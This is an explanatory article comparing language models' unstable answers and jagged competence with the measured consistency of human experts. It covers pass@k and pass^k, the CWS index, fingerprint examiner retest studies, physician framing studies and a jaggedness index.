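# Jagged competence and unstable answers in language models, compared with the reliability of human experts

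## Average accuracy and the kinds of reliability

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to continue the text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which now match or beat human experts on many written exams. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that models score above 90% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. For that reason they introduce a harder exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

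The same models still get simple things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, collects elementary problems. In one of them, models from more than one developer answered incorrectly when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Models may also change an answer when a user repeats the question, rewords it or objects to the reply. Human experts contradict themselves too, and researchers have measured how much. Comparing the two takes care because people use "reliable" in several senses, and an exam score alone measures few of them.

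A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest case, a researcher gives the model each item once, in one wording, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers, which is the model's average accuracy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers give a score from a single run, with one attempt per item, even for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools.

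Suppose three candidates each score 90 on a 100-item exam. Candidate A fails the ten hardest items and would fail the same ten at every sitting. Candidate B also fails the same ten items every time, but they are scattered through the exam and some are very easy. Candidate C has no particular weak spots, answers each item correctly nine times in ten, and happened to miss ten at this sitting. These differences are not visible from the scores alone.

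### Why one question can get two answers

In a language model, C's pattern follows from the way the model generates text, though in a person it would look like carelessness. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely token. Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities, so a single different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. Bjarnason and his co-authors observed this when they ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 software problems. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and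 ended in different solution strategies.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score for the whole benchmark varied from run to run even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and every run should be identical. The standard deviations could exceed 1.5 percentage points. They attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers process many users' requests in batches. Users of many recent models can't set the temperature to zero, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't let users change the temperature (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

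### Success probability, pass@k and pass^k

Because a model may answer the same item differently each time, the natural measure for an item is its success probability, p, which is how often the model would answer correctly if asked many times, starting afresh each time. This probability can vary enormously between items. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, shows three problems from one test on which the same model has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

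An average hides these differences. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%, which is not its success rate on any task. They also stress that the probability of success, p, depends on the item, the model and the marking rule, so an item that is nearly hopeless for one model may be routine for another. A and B each have p = 1 on ninety items and p = 0 on ten, while C has p = 0.9 on all hundred.

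Two measures turn success probability into something closer to what a user would notice. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item is right. The other, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts are right. If the attempts are independent of one another, then for an item with success probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an item with p = 0.75 and three attempts, where pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. For the same item, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

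Chen's team adopted pass@k from earlier research on code, where a programmer can run several candidate programs through automatic tests and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which every customer needs the right outcome and nobody picks the best of several attempts.

The score for a whole exam is the average of the measure over its items. For any k, A's ninety good items contribute 1 each and its ten bad ones contribute 0, so repetition doesn't change the average. The same holds for B. For C, each item contributes 1 − 0.1⁴ to pass@4 and 0.9⁴ to pass^4.

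| Candidate | Items failed | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the ten hardest, always | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | ten scattered items, always | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | any item, one time in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

The averaging has to come last. Raising the 90% average to the fourth power gives 65.6% for all three candidates, which is right for C but badly wrong for A and B. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this shortcut, which is tempting because published scores rarely include anything but the average.

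C's 99.99% chance of giving at least one right answer in four tries is useful only to somebody who can recognise that answer. When Chen's team let a fine-tuned version of Codex write 100 programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed the tests, it solved 77.5% of the problems. When they chose one program without the tests, taking the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt. An easier way to improve a true C is to ask five times and take the majority answer. This raises accuracy on each item from 90% to about 99% if the errors are independent, but it does not help A or B.

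Real systems fall between these pure cases. Bjarnason and his co-authors tested an agent that ran on the coding model DeepSWE-preview. It solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If it had been like C, with the same chance on every problem, the formulas would give about 88% for pass@5 and 0.5% for pass^5. If it had always failed a fixed list of problems, like A or B, both figures would have stayed at 34.4%. So the agent nearly always solves some problems, never solves many others, and solves the rest only by chance. These were open models of modest strength, but stronger models also score lower when they must succeed consistently. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of the elementary items right on one attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts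 and across groups of four closely related items.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. A wide gap between them means a model can sometimes do a task but not consistently. C's gap is 34 points. A and B have no gap, so a narrow gap isn't by itself a good sign.

Researchers can't observe p directly, so they put each item to the model n times and estimate from the number of right answers. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives estimates of pass^k that are too high on average. With ten attempts at each item, this method would give C a pass^4 of about 69.8%, when the true value is 65.6%. The standard estimators remove this bias by calculating the share of groups of k attempts in which every answer is right. Ten attempts contain 210 groups of four. If nine of the ten attempts were right, 126 of those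 groups contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^4 for that item is 126/210, or 60%. An item with ten right answers gets 100%. Over many items, the average of these estimates approaches the true value.

Succeeding on every run doesn't prove that an agent's success probability on a task is 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business workflow tasks with 20 runs per task, far more than most benchmarks use. An agent with a success probability of 0.99 on a task would still succeed on all 20 runs about 82% of the time.

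### Telling B from A

Repeating the exam separates C from A and B, but it cannot separate A from B, whose results differ only in which items they miss. Separating those two requires knowing how hard each item is for people. If the hundred items are ordered by how many people answer them correctly, from most to fewest, A gets the first ninety right and the last ten wrong, while B's wrong answers are scattered throughout. C's are also scattered on any single sitting, so telling all three apart takes both the ordering and the repetition.

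A user who has seen A solve a hard problem can safely give it easier ones. This isn't true of B, whose failures are an extreme form of what researchers call jagged competence, success on tasks people find hard together with failure on similar or easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a model which fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks is easier to debug and safer to deploy than one which fails on a different subset in each run. That is a good argument for preferring A to C. It applies to B only to the extent that somebody has already identified the subset, and the list of ten exam items doesn't help a user predict failures on questions the exam didn't include. B may even be the hardest of the three to guard against, because it may give the same wrong answer every time, while C's mistakes tend to show up when a user asks twice and gets two different answers.

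### Consistency, dependability and the precision of a score

Consistency means giving the same answer each time, whether or not it is right. A student who always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent. Rabanser's group measure something close to this by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate, and averaging the results. A task scores 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A and B score 1 on this measure and C scores 0.64. A candidate who failed every item would also score 1, because the researchers wanted a number that doesn't simply follow accuracy. However, the measure counts only whether each attempt succeeded, so an agent that fails a task in five different ways on five attempts is rated fully consistent.

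Dependability is a much stricter standard. A dependable candidate is right every time across a whole class of tasks, whatever the wording and whether or not the user objects. Even a perfect pass^k doesn't show this, since all k attempts start from the same text. A may be dependable on items below a certain level of difficulty, but the exam didn't test this because it presented each item once, in one wording. Neither B nor C is dependable on any class of tasks that a user could describe in advance, and no candidate is dependable on the whole exam, since all of them scored below 100.

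Engineers use "reliability" and "dependability" somewhat differently. Rabanser's group explain that in engineering, reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and dependability includes reliability along with availability, safety, integrity and ease of maintenance. The group doubt that the engineering definition of reliability can yet apply to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what range of demands an agent will meet or what conditions it will work under.

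The most confusing other use of "reliability" comes from test theory, the branch of psychology that studies exams. There it means how precisely scores measure the people who took the test or, more strictly, how much of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences between them. A test is reliable in this sense if the same people would get similar scores on an equivalent test, however erratic their answers to individual questions are.

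The three candidates show how different the two ideas are. If the hundred items are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error estimates how far a score of 90 might be from the candidate's accuracy on the whole pool. Milletarì and Kundu's formula adds two sources of error, the differences in success probability between items and the luck of each attempt, and divides by the number of items. All the error comes from the choice of items for A and B and from luck for C, but the standard error is 3 percentage points for each of them. With 10,000 items, it would shrink to 0.3 points for all three. The exam would then show very precisely that each is a 90% candidate, but it would be no more useful for telling them apart.

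Asking every item a hundred times does separate C from A and B, since C's error falls to 0.3 points while theirs stays at 3. But repeated attempts give no information about items the exam left out. Researchers who count each repetition as a new item get error bars that are far too small, by a factor of nearly three in a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Several questions about the same passage of text are not independent evidence either, so Anthropic recommends correcting the standard error for them.

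A score of 90 fits A, B and C equally well, so it doesn't show which of them a candidate resembles. When the candidate is a human professional, people tend to picture A, whose knowledge runs out where the subject gets difficult.

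## How consistent human experts are

People who think of experts as reliable expect a fingerprint examiner to reach the same verdict every time she compares the same two prints, and a physician to choose the same treatment however a colleague phrases the odds. They expect both to make mistakes only on hard cases. Researchers have tested these expectations on working professionals, though not as often as one might hope.

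### What makes someone an expert

Definitions of expertise require less than A's pattern. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe expertise as skill in one domain, gained through experience and training, and note that the ability to escape checkmate has nothing to do with the ability to detect fraud. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, come closer to the popular idea, arguing that in most fields the mark of an expert is doing a practised task consistently well. Such consistency is a matter of degree, and their definition doesn't specify how to measure it.

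An expert's accuracy is easy to measure where there is an answer key, but many professions have none. Nobody can look up the correct sentence for a burglary or the correct grade for an essay. In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed minimum conditions for expert judgment in such fields. The central one, as summarised in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), is that an expert should give similar judgments when cases are alike and different judgments when they differ. Einhorn also proposed using agreement among experts as a substitute for the correct answer, but Weiss and colleagues object that people may agree on poor answers.

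Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, built a measure that does without agreement. They combined the other two requirements, discrimination between different cases and consistency on similar ones, because either is easy to achieve alone. A physician who tells every patient that the chance of heart failure is 50% never contradicts herself, and one who picks numbers at random will usually give two patients different ones. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, divides one quality by the lack of the other:

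CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, a researcher shows each judge every case more than once. With k cases and r judgments of each, the usual formulas are:

discrimination = r × Σ(case mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(judgment − case mean)² / (k × (r − 1))

This is the F-ratio from analysis of variance, which the statistician William Cochran had earlier proposed for comparing ways of recording responses. A judge who answered at random would score around 1 on a test with many cases.

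Suppose three physicians each see the files of three patients twice and estimate the probability of heart failure as a percentage. Patient 1 is healthy, patient 2 is a borderline case and patient 3 is seriously ill.

| Physician | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Moss | 0, 40 | 30, 70 | 60, 100 | 1,800 | 800 | 2.25 |
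| Reid | 75, 85 | 45, 55 | 15, 25 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

Hale's averages for the three patients are 20, 50 and 80, and her overall average is 50, so the squared distances from it are 900, 0 and 900. Doubling their sum, because she judged each patient twice, and then dividing by 2 gives 1,800. Each of her six estimates is 5 points from her average for that patient, so the squared distances add up to 150, and dividing by 3 gives 50. Moss has the same averages, but each of his estimates is 20 points from his average for that patient, so his inconsistency is sixteen times as large.

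Reid gives the healthy patient the highest probability both times, so she is consistent but wrong. Her score still equals Hale's because the formula doesn't use the right answers. The index's inventors think a good judge will have a high CWS, but they accept that a high CWS doesn't guarantee good judgment. The measure Rabanser's group uses for agents' consistency has the same weakness.

Weiss and colleagues compared CWS with accuracy on two tasks with right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The researchers ranked the participants by CWS and by average distance from the right answer or the target. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So consistent people tended to be accurate, with plenty of exceptions. Mellers and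 colleagues found something similar when they studied "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. When asked to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" in statements about different events, superforecasters were at least as consistent as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates.

*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, examined how people judge the danger of flying in bad weather. It found no relationship between flight experience and scores on the CWS index, and qualified pilots didn't differ significantly from geography students. Either the pilots had no special skill at rating these scenarios or the index failed to detect it.

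### The same case twice

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged identical cases twice, including only those where the task resembled their daily work. He distinguished internal consistency, where the repeated case appears in the same session, from temporal stability, where it reappears a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between the two measures and across fields. Most of the studies came from medicine, psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. They varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

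Forensic science has since supplied some better evidence. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test, giving each of them 25 pairs of prints they had already compared. Nobody told them that the pairs were repeats. Each pair consisted of a mark like those found at crime scenes and a clean print from a known person, and the examiner could declare a match, rule out the finger or reach no conclusion. The researchers knew whether each pair matched, and they had chosen difficult pairs, so the examiners probably changed their minds more often than they would in routine work.

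The fingerprint examiners repeated 89.1% of their correct matches and 90.6% of their correct exclusions. Most changes were to or from "no conclusion". In the 1,437 repeated comparisons across the two randomly chosen sets, examiners changed 168 decisions, and only 9 of those changes were from a match to an exclusion. No examiner went from an exclusion to a false match. The researchers attribute much of the variation to borderline evidence, where examiners have to sort prints of continuously varying quality into a few verdicts.

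The changes were also concentrated on certain pairs. Of the 389 matching pairs in the retest, examiners had at first agreed unanimously on 257 whether to declare a match, and on only 2 of these did an examiner later decide differently. The examiners' own ratings of difficulty predicted where the trouble would be:

| First decision | Examiner's rating of the comparison | Same examiner repeats it | Another examiner reaches it |
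|---|---|---|---|
| Match | obvious to medium | 92% | 85% |
| Match | difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion | obvious to medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion | difficult or very difficult | 70% | 50% |

Forgetting explains little of the examiners' inconsistency. When they judged whether a mark was good enough to support a match, they repeated their earlier answer 92.2% of the time after a median of seven days and 89.7% after seven months.

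Retests help show whether examiners' errors come from fixed weak spots, like A's, or from luck, like C's. Ulery and colleagues deliberately brought back 226 matching pairs that an examiner had wrongly excluded. The same examiner excluded 68 of them again, or 30%. Of 792 other matching pairs that examiners hadn't wrongly excluded the first time, they wrongly excluded 24 on the retest, or 3%. If errors were pure luck, the two rates would be about the same, and if they all came from fixed weak spots, the first rate would be 100%. Part of the tenfold gap comes from error-prone examiners, who supplied more of the 226 pairs. Still, examiners didn't repeat most of the 226 mistakes.

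False matches, which could help to convict an innocent person, were much rarer. Examiners made six in the first test, a rate of 0.1%, and repeated none of the four that the researchers could retest. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a similar imbalance in a test of 226 examiners on palm prints, with rates of 9.5% for false exclusions and 0.7% for false matches. The review attributes this to examiners setting their thresholds to avoid wrong identifications, which means they miss more true ones.

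Medical estimates seem to be less stable. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Skånér, Strender and Bring, who gave 27 general practitioners 45 written cases based on real patients and asked for the probability of heart failure in each. Five cases appeared twice. The doctor's two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, between 11 and 20 points apart 25% of the time, and further apart 13% of the time. Five repeated cases per doctor is a small sample, and the researchers couldn't determine which estimate was more accurate. A 15-point difference might also matter more for treatment when the estimate drops from 55% to 40% than when it drops from 90% to 75%.

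### Fields where experts do well

For a long time, research on experts gave contradictory results. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the contradiction to the kinds of experts studied. Decision researchers tended to find experts unimpressive and had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive psychologists tended to admire experts and had mostly studied static domains such as physics. Shanteau expected experts to perform well when problems are predictable and repetitive, feedback is available, and the expert can break a problem into parts.

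The lists that Mellers and colleagues draw from earlier research fit this fairly well. Studies have found that parole officers, court judges, investment managers and politicians make inaccurate predictions. But meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are well calibrated in their own fields, so events they rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and agreed closely with each other. Differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters, and a task's predictability was a very good indicator of how accurate the forecasts would be.

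To explain why, Mellers and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein (2009), psychologists who had studied the errors and the successes of expert intuition, respectively. They argue that expert predictions are better when the environment provides regular, clear feedback and repeated opportunities to learn. Larrick and Feiler add that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes another forecast that same day. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffended, and never learns what the prisoners who were kept in prison would have done if released.

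Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, which, as Reid shows, doesn't always go with consistency. The two probably usually go together in fields with good feedback, though, because a forecaster who was consistently wrong would soon find out. Fingerprint examination is hard to fit to the theory. The prints don't change, which should help, but in real casework examiners have no known answers to check their conclusions against and learn from.

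### Wording and patients' requests

The classic study of how wording affects medical choices is McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read the outcomes as chances of living and others as chances of dying. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) reprint both versions in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. In the survival version, 90 of every 100 surgical patients live through the period after the operation and 34 are alive after five years. In the mortality version, 10 die in that period and 66 die within five years. For radiation, the wording changed from all 100 living through the treatment to none dying during it.

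The two versions contain the same facts, yet 18% of respondents chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26% of people would have chosen differently had they read the other version. These figures combine all respondents, but Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

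Radiation is safer at first and surgery gives a better chance of surviving five years, so a reasonable person could choose either. Switching between them isn't quite the same as getting a reworded exam question wrong. The physicians were also choosing as imaginary patients, which isn't their job. Still, the study shows that despite their medical training, their answers changed with wording that should have made no difference.

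For pressure from another person, the best evidence comes from a trial in ordinary surgeries. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in California and New York State. Each doctor was to see one actor with the symptoms of major depression and one with those of adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to stress. In about a third of visits the actor asked for an advertised antidepressant by its brand name, in a third the actor asked about medication in general terms, and in the rest the actor asked for nothing. Doctors suspected an actor in 13% of cases. The share of visits that ended with an antidepressant was:

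| Symptoms | No request | General request | Request for a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

The requests changed diagnoses as well as prescriptions. *Actor-patients' requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that doctors were more likely to consider and record depression when actors asked for medication, even though the scripted symptoms were the same. For actors playing patients with major depression, the rate was 88% with a request and 65% without one. For actors playing patients with adjustment disorder, it was 50% with a request and 18% without one.

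Giving way to a request sometimes led to better care. Doctors offered at least minimally acceptable care, meaning a drug, a referral or a prompt follow-up, to 98% of the actors portraying major depression who made a general request and to only 56% of those who asked for nothing. A doctor can also learn something from a request, such as that the patient is willing to take the drug. The case for giving way is weaker for adjustment disorder, where requesting a drug by brand name raised prescribing from 10% to 55%. The trial is the nearest human counterpart here to a chatbot user's objection, but the actors spoke before the doctor had decided, so it didn't measure how often doctors abandon a correct opinion they have already given.

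### Whether experts' mistakes follow difficulty

On average, human experts do worse on harder cases, at least when the gap in difficulty is wide. *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reported that in 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases and to rate their confidence in each diagnosis. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, according to *Study: Physician Confidence Not Linked to Diagnostic Accuracy* (Becker's Hospital Review). Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

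These results allow few difficulty inversions, in which somebody solves the harder of two problems but fails the easier one. The physicians diagnosed the harder cases correctly in 5.8% of 236 attempts, or about 14 times, so at most about 14 of the 118 physicians could have solved a hard case and missed an easy one. But inversions are bound to be rare when nearly everybody fails the hard cases. A fairer test would need hard cases that perhaps a third of physicians solve.

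Difficulty doesn't always predict accuracy either. Hertwig (2013) studied patients with nonspecific complaints, whose symptoms could point to many illnesses, and found no significant association between case difficulty and diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy did depend on how the clues in a patient's history fitted together. More experienced clinicians were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. The fingerprint examiners' difficulty ratings predicted well which decisions they would change, but not which false exclusions they would repeat.

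Knowing which cases are hard is a useful skill. A fingerprint examiner who rates a comparison as very difficult gives a supervisor good reason to ask for a second opinion. The physicians in Meyer's study gave much less warning of difficult cases, and they requested fewer additional tests when they were more confident.

### A fair human standard

Human experts are unreliable too, which is a fair reply to complaints about a language model's unstable answers if the complaint is only that the model isn't fully dependable. The fingerprint examiners withdrew or reversed about one correct match in ten, and the family doctors' prescriptions followed their patients' requests. People still consider both groups experts, so uniform dependability can't be what defines an expert.

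The reply is much weaker as a defence of a particular model, because it doesn't specify which experts or which mistakes. The same model could look good compared with general practitioners estimating the likelihood of heart failure and bad compared with weather forecasters. The comparison should be with the people who would otherwise do the task. If those people are inconsistent, as magistrates were when Dhami and Ayton (2001) gave them repeated bail decisions, matching them may not be good enough.

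Experts and models can also change their answers equally often but in very different ways. Fingerprint examiners mostly changed their decisions on comparisons that other examiners also found doubtful, and mostly to or from "no conclusion". A model that changed the same share of its answers, but on easy items and from right to wrong, would be much less reliable. A fair test would therefore let both experts and models decline to answer, and would report results separately for easy and hard items.

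A fair comparison between models and experts should also account for how much their work is checked. Ulery and colleagues estimate that if a second fingerprint examiner independently checked every exclusion, the rate of false exclusions would fall from 8.8% to 1.7%, compared with 2.7% if the same examiner rechecked the pair months later. A laboratory that uses independent checks is more reliable than any of its examiners, so an unchecked model should be compared with an unchecked examiner, and a model with a reviewer should be compared with the whole laboratory.

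According to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, stated in 2016 that empirical studies must show a forensic method to be accurate, repeatable and reproducible. Testing a model by this standard on fingerprints like those in Ulery's study would mean giving it the same pairs twice. To equal the examiners, it would have to repeat about 92% of its matches on comparisons that examiners find obvious to medium and 69% on difficult ones, and make no more than about one false match per thousand comparisons of prints from different fingers.

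## What jagged competence means and how it is measured

Candidate B, an invented example of jagged competence, missed the same ten scattered questions at every sitting, including some very easy ones. Writers on AI also use "jagged" for other patterns, and the measures researchers have proposed would miss much of what is wrong with B.

### Where the word came from

The metaphor of jaggedness began with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of management consultants working with and without GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The paper proposed that the capabilities of AI form a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. A worker therefore can't tell from a task's apparent difficulty whether AI can do it.

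The 2023 paper also describes the frontier by its effect on people who use AI. The journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), includes that effect in the definition, so the frontier separates tasks on which AI assistance improves people's work from tasks on which it makes their work worse. The two definitions can classify the same task differently. A model that always fails at a task may do no harm if everybody notices, while one that succeeds nine times in ten may do a lot of harm if people stop checking it. The later definition describes people and AI together, so the earlier one is more useful for comparing a model with an expert.

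Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves rather than to the frontier. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a post of 25 July 2024, he described models that solved complex mathematical problems but couldn't correctly say which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Other models could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped.

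Karpathy introduced the phrase as his own. According to *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list (O'Toole, 2026), Ethan Mollick, one of the consultant study's authors, replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and after another twenty minutes Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Mollick had also written about the "jagged frontier of AI capability" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog three weeks earlier, on 4 July (Willison, 2024). O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy, which seems likely, though Karpathy wasn't sure.

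Karpathy's phrase changed the idea. Dell'Acqua's group compared tasks of similar difficulty, whereas most of Karpathy's examples pair a very hard task with a very easy one. Later writers have used both senses and some looser ones. In her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes excellent performance on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) applies the term to any combination of strong performance with failures on particular inputs. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) looks for differences between general and scientific creativity and between scientific topics, and describes the systematic study of jaggedness as still at an early stage.

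### Three patterns that share a name

People may call a model jagged because it is much better at some subjects than others, because it fails a question closely resembling one it has just solved, or because it solves questions people find hard and fails ones they find easy, a pattern called difficulty inversion. A model can have any of these traits without the others.

A hypothetical twelve-question test has two easy, two medium and two hard questions in each of mathematics and chemistry, with difficulty measured by how many people answer correctly. The two questions in each pair differ only in their numbers and are equally difficult for people. Systems D, E and F take the test, and each always gives the same answers, so chance does not affect the scores. The table shows how many questions in each pair each system gets right.

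| System | Mathematics: easy, medium, hard | Chemistry: easy, medium, hard | Total | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 8 of 12 | uneven across subjects |
| E | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 12 | fails beside its successes |
| F | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 8 of 12 | difficulty inversions |

D is excellent at mathematics and poor at chemistry. Within each subject, it never fails a question that is easier than one it solves, and it treats twin questions alike. It solves hard mathematics questions and fails medium chemistry questions, as many mathematicians would. Inversions are therefore most informative within a single subject.

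E and F each have identical scores in the two subjects. E has no inversions, since the medium questions it solves are exactly as difficult as the twins it fails. F either solves both twins in a pair or fails both, but it fails all the easy questions and solves all the harder ones.

D's user can learn not to use it for chemistry beyond the basics, and F's user can also learn a rule, though an odd one. E's user is worse off, because E's success on one medium question gives no assurance about the next one like it. Human experts resemble D almost by definition, since expertise is skill in one domain. Being stronger in some fields than in others therefore does little to distinguish a model from a professional, so the comparison has to rest on the patterns in E and F.

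Separate scores for each subject are enough to detect pattern D, but detecting E requires pairs of nearly identical questions, and detecting F requires a record of how people did on every item. Inversions are easy to count from that record. Candidates A and B each solved 90 of the 100 items and failed 10, so each has 900 pairs of a solved item and a failed one. A failed the ten hardest items and so has no inversions. If B's failures are spread evenly through the order of difficulty, B has about 450. Anyone will have some inversions between items of nearly equal difficulty, so a careful count would include only pairs that are far apart in that order.

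### An index based on human scores

The most explicit proposal for a single number comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a list of tasks and a group of people who have done each one. For every task they subtract the people's average μ from the model's score x and divide by the people's standard deviation σ. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person in the group. They then clip it at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

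z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Clipping prevents one enormously superhuman result from swamping the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over the N tasks:

J = √(Σ(z′ − mean of z′)² / N)

J measures how unevenly a model performs relative to people, regardless of its overall level. J is 0 if the model's lead over people, or its deficit, is the same on every task. The largest possible value is C.

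Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
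| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and J = 0.91. The newer model scores higher on both tests, and its scores are less uneven because it gained more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

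Morris and colleagues make clear that this is only an illustration. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores and does not reflect anything else the models can do. It also depends heavily on how many tests of each kind are on the list. If the list had ten mathematics contests, each with a z-score of 1.99, and one set of puzzles at −1.02, J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from 1.50 to 0.87, even though the model had not changed.

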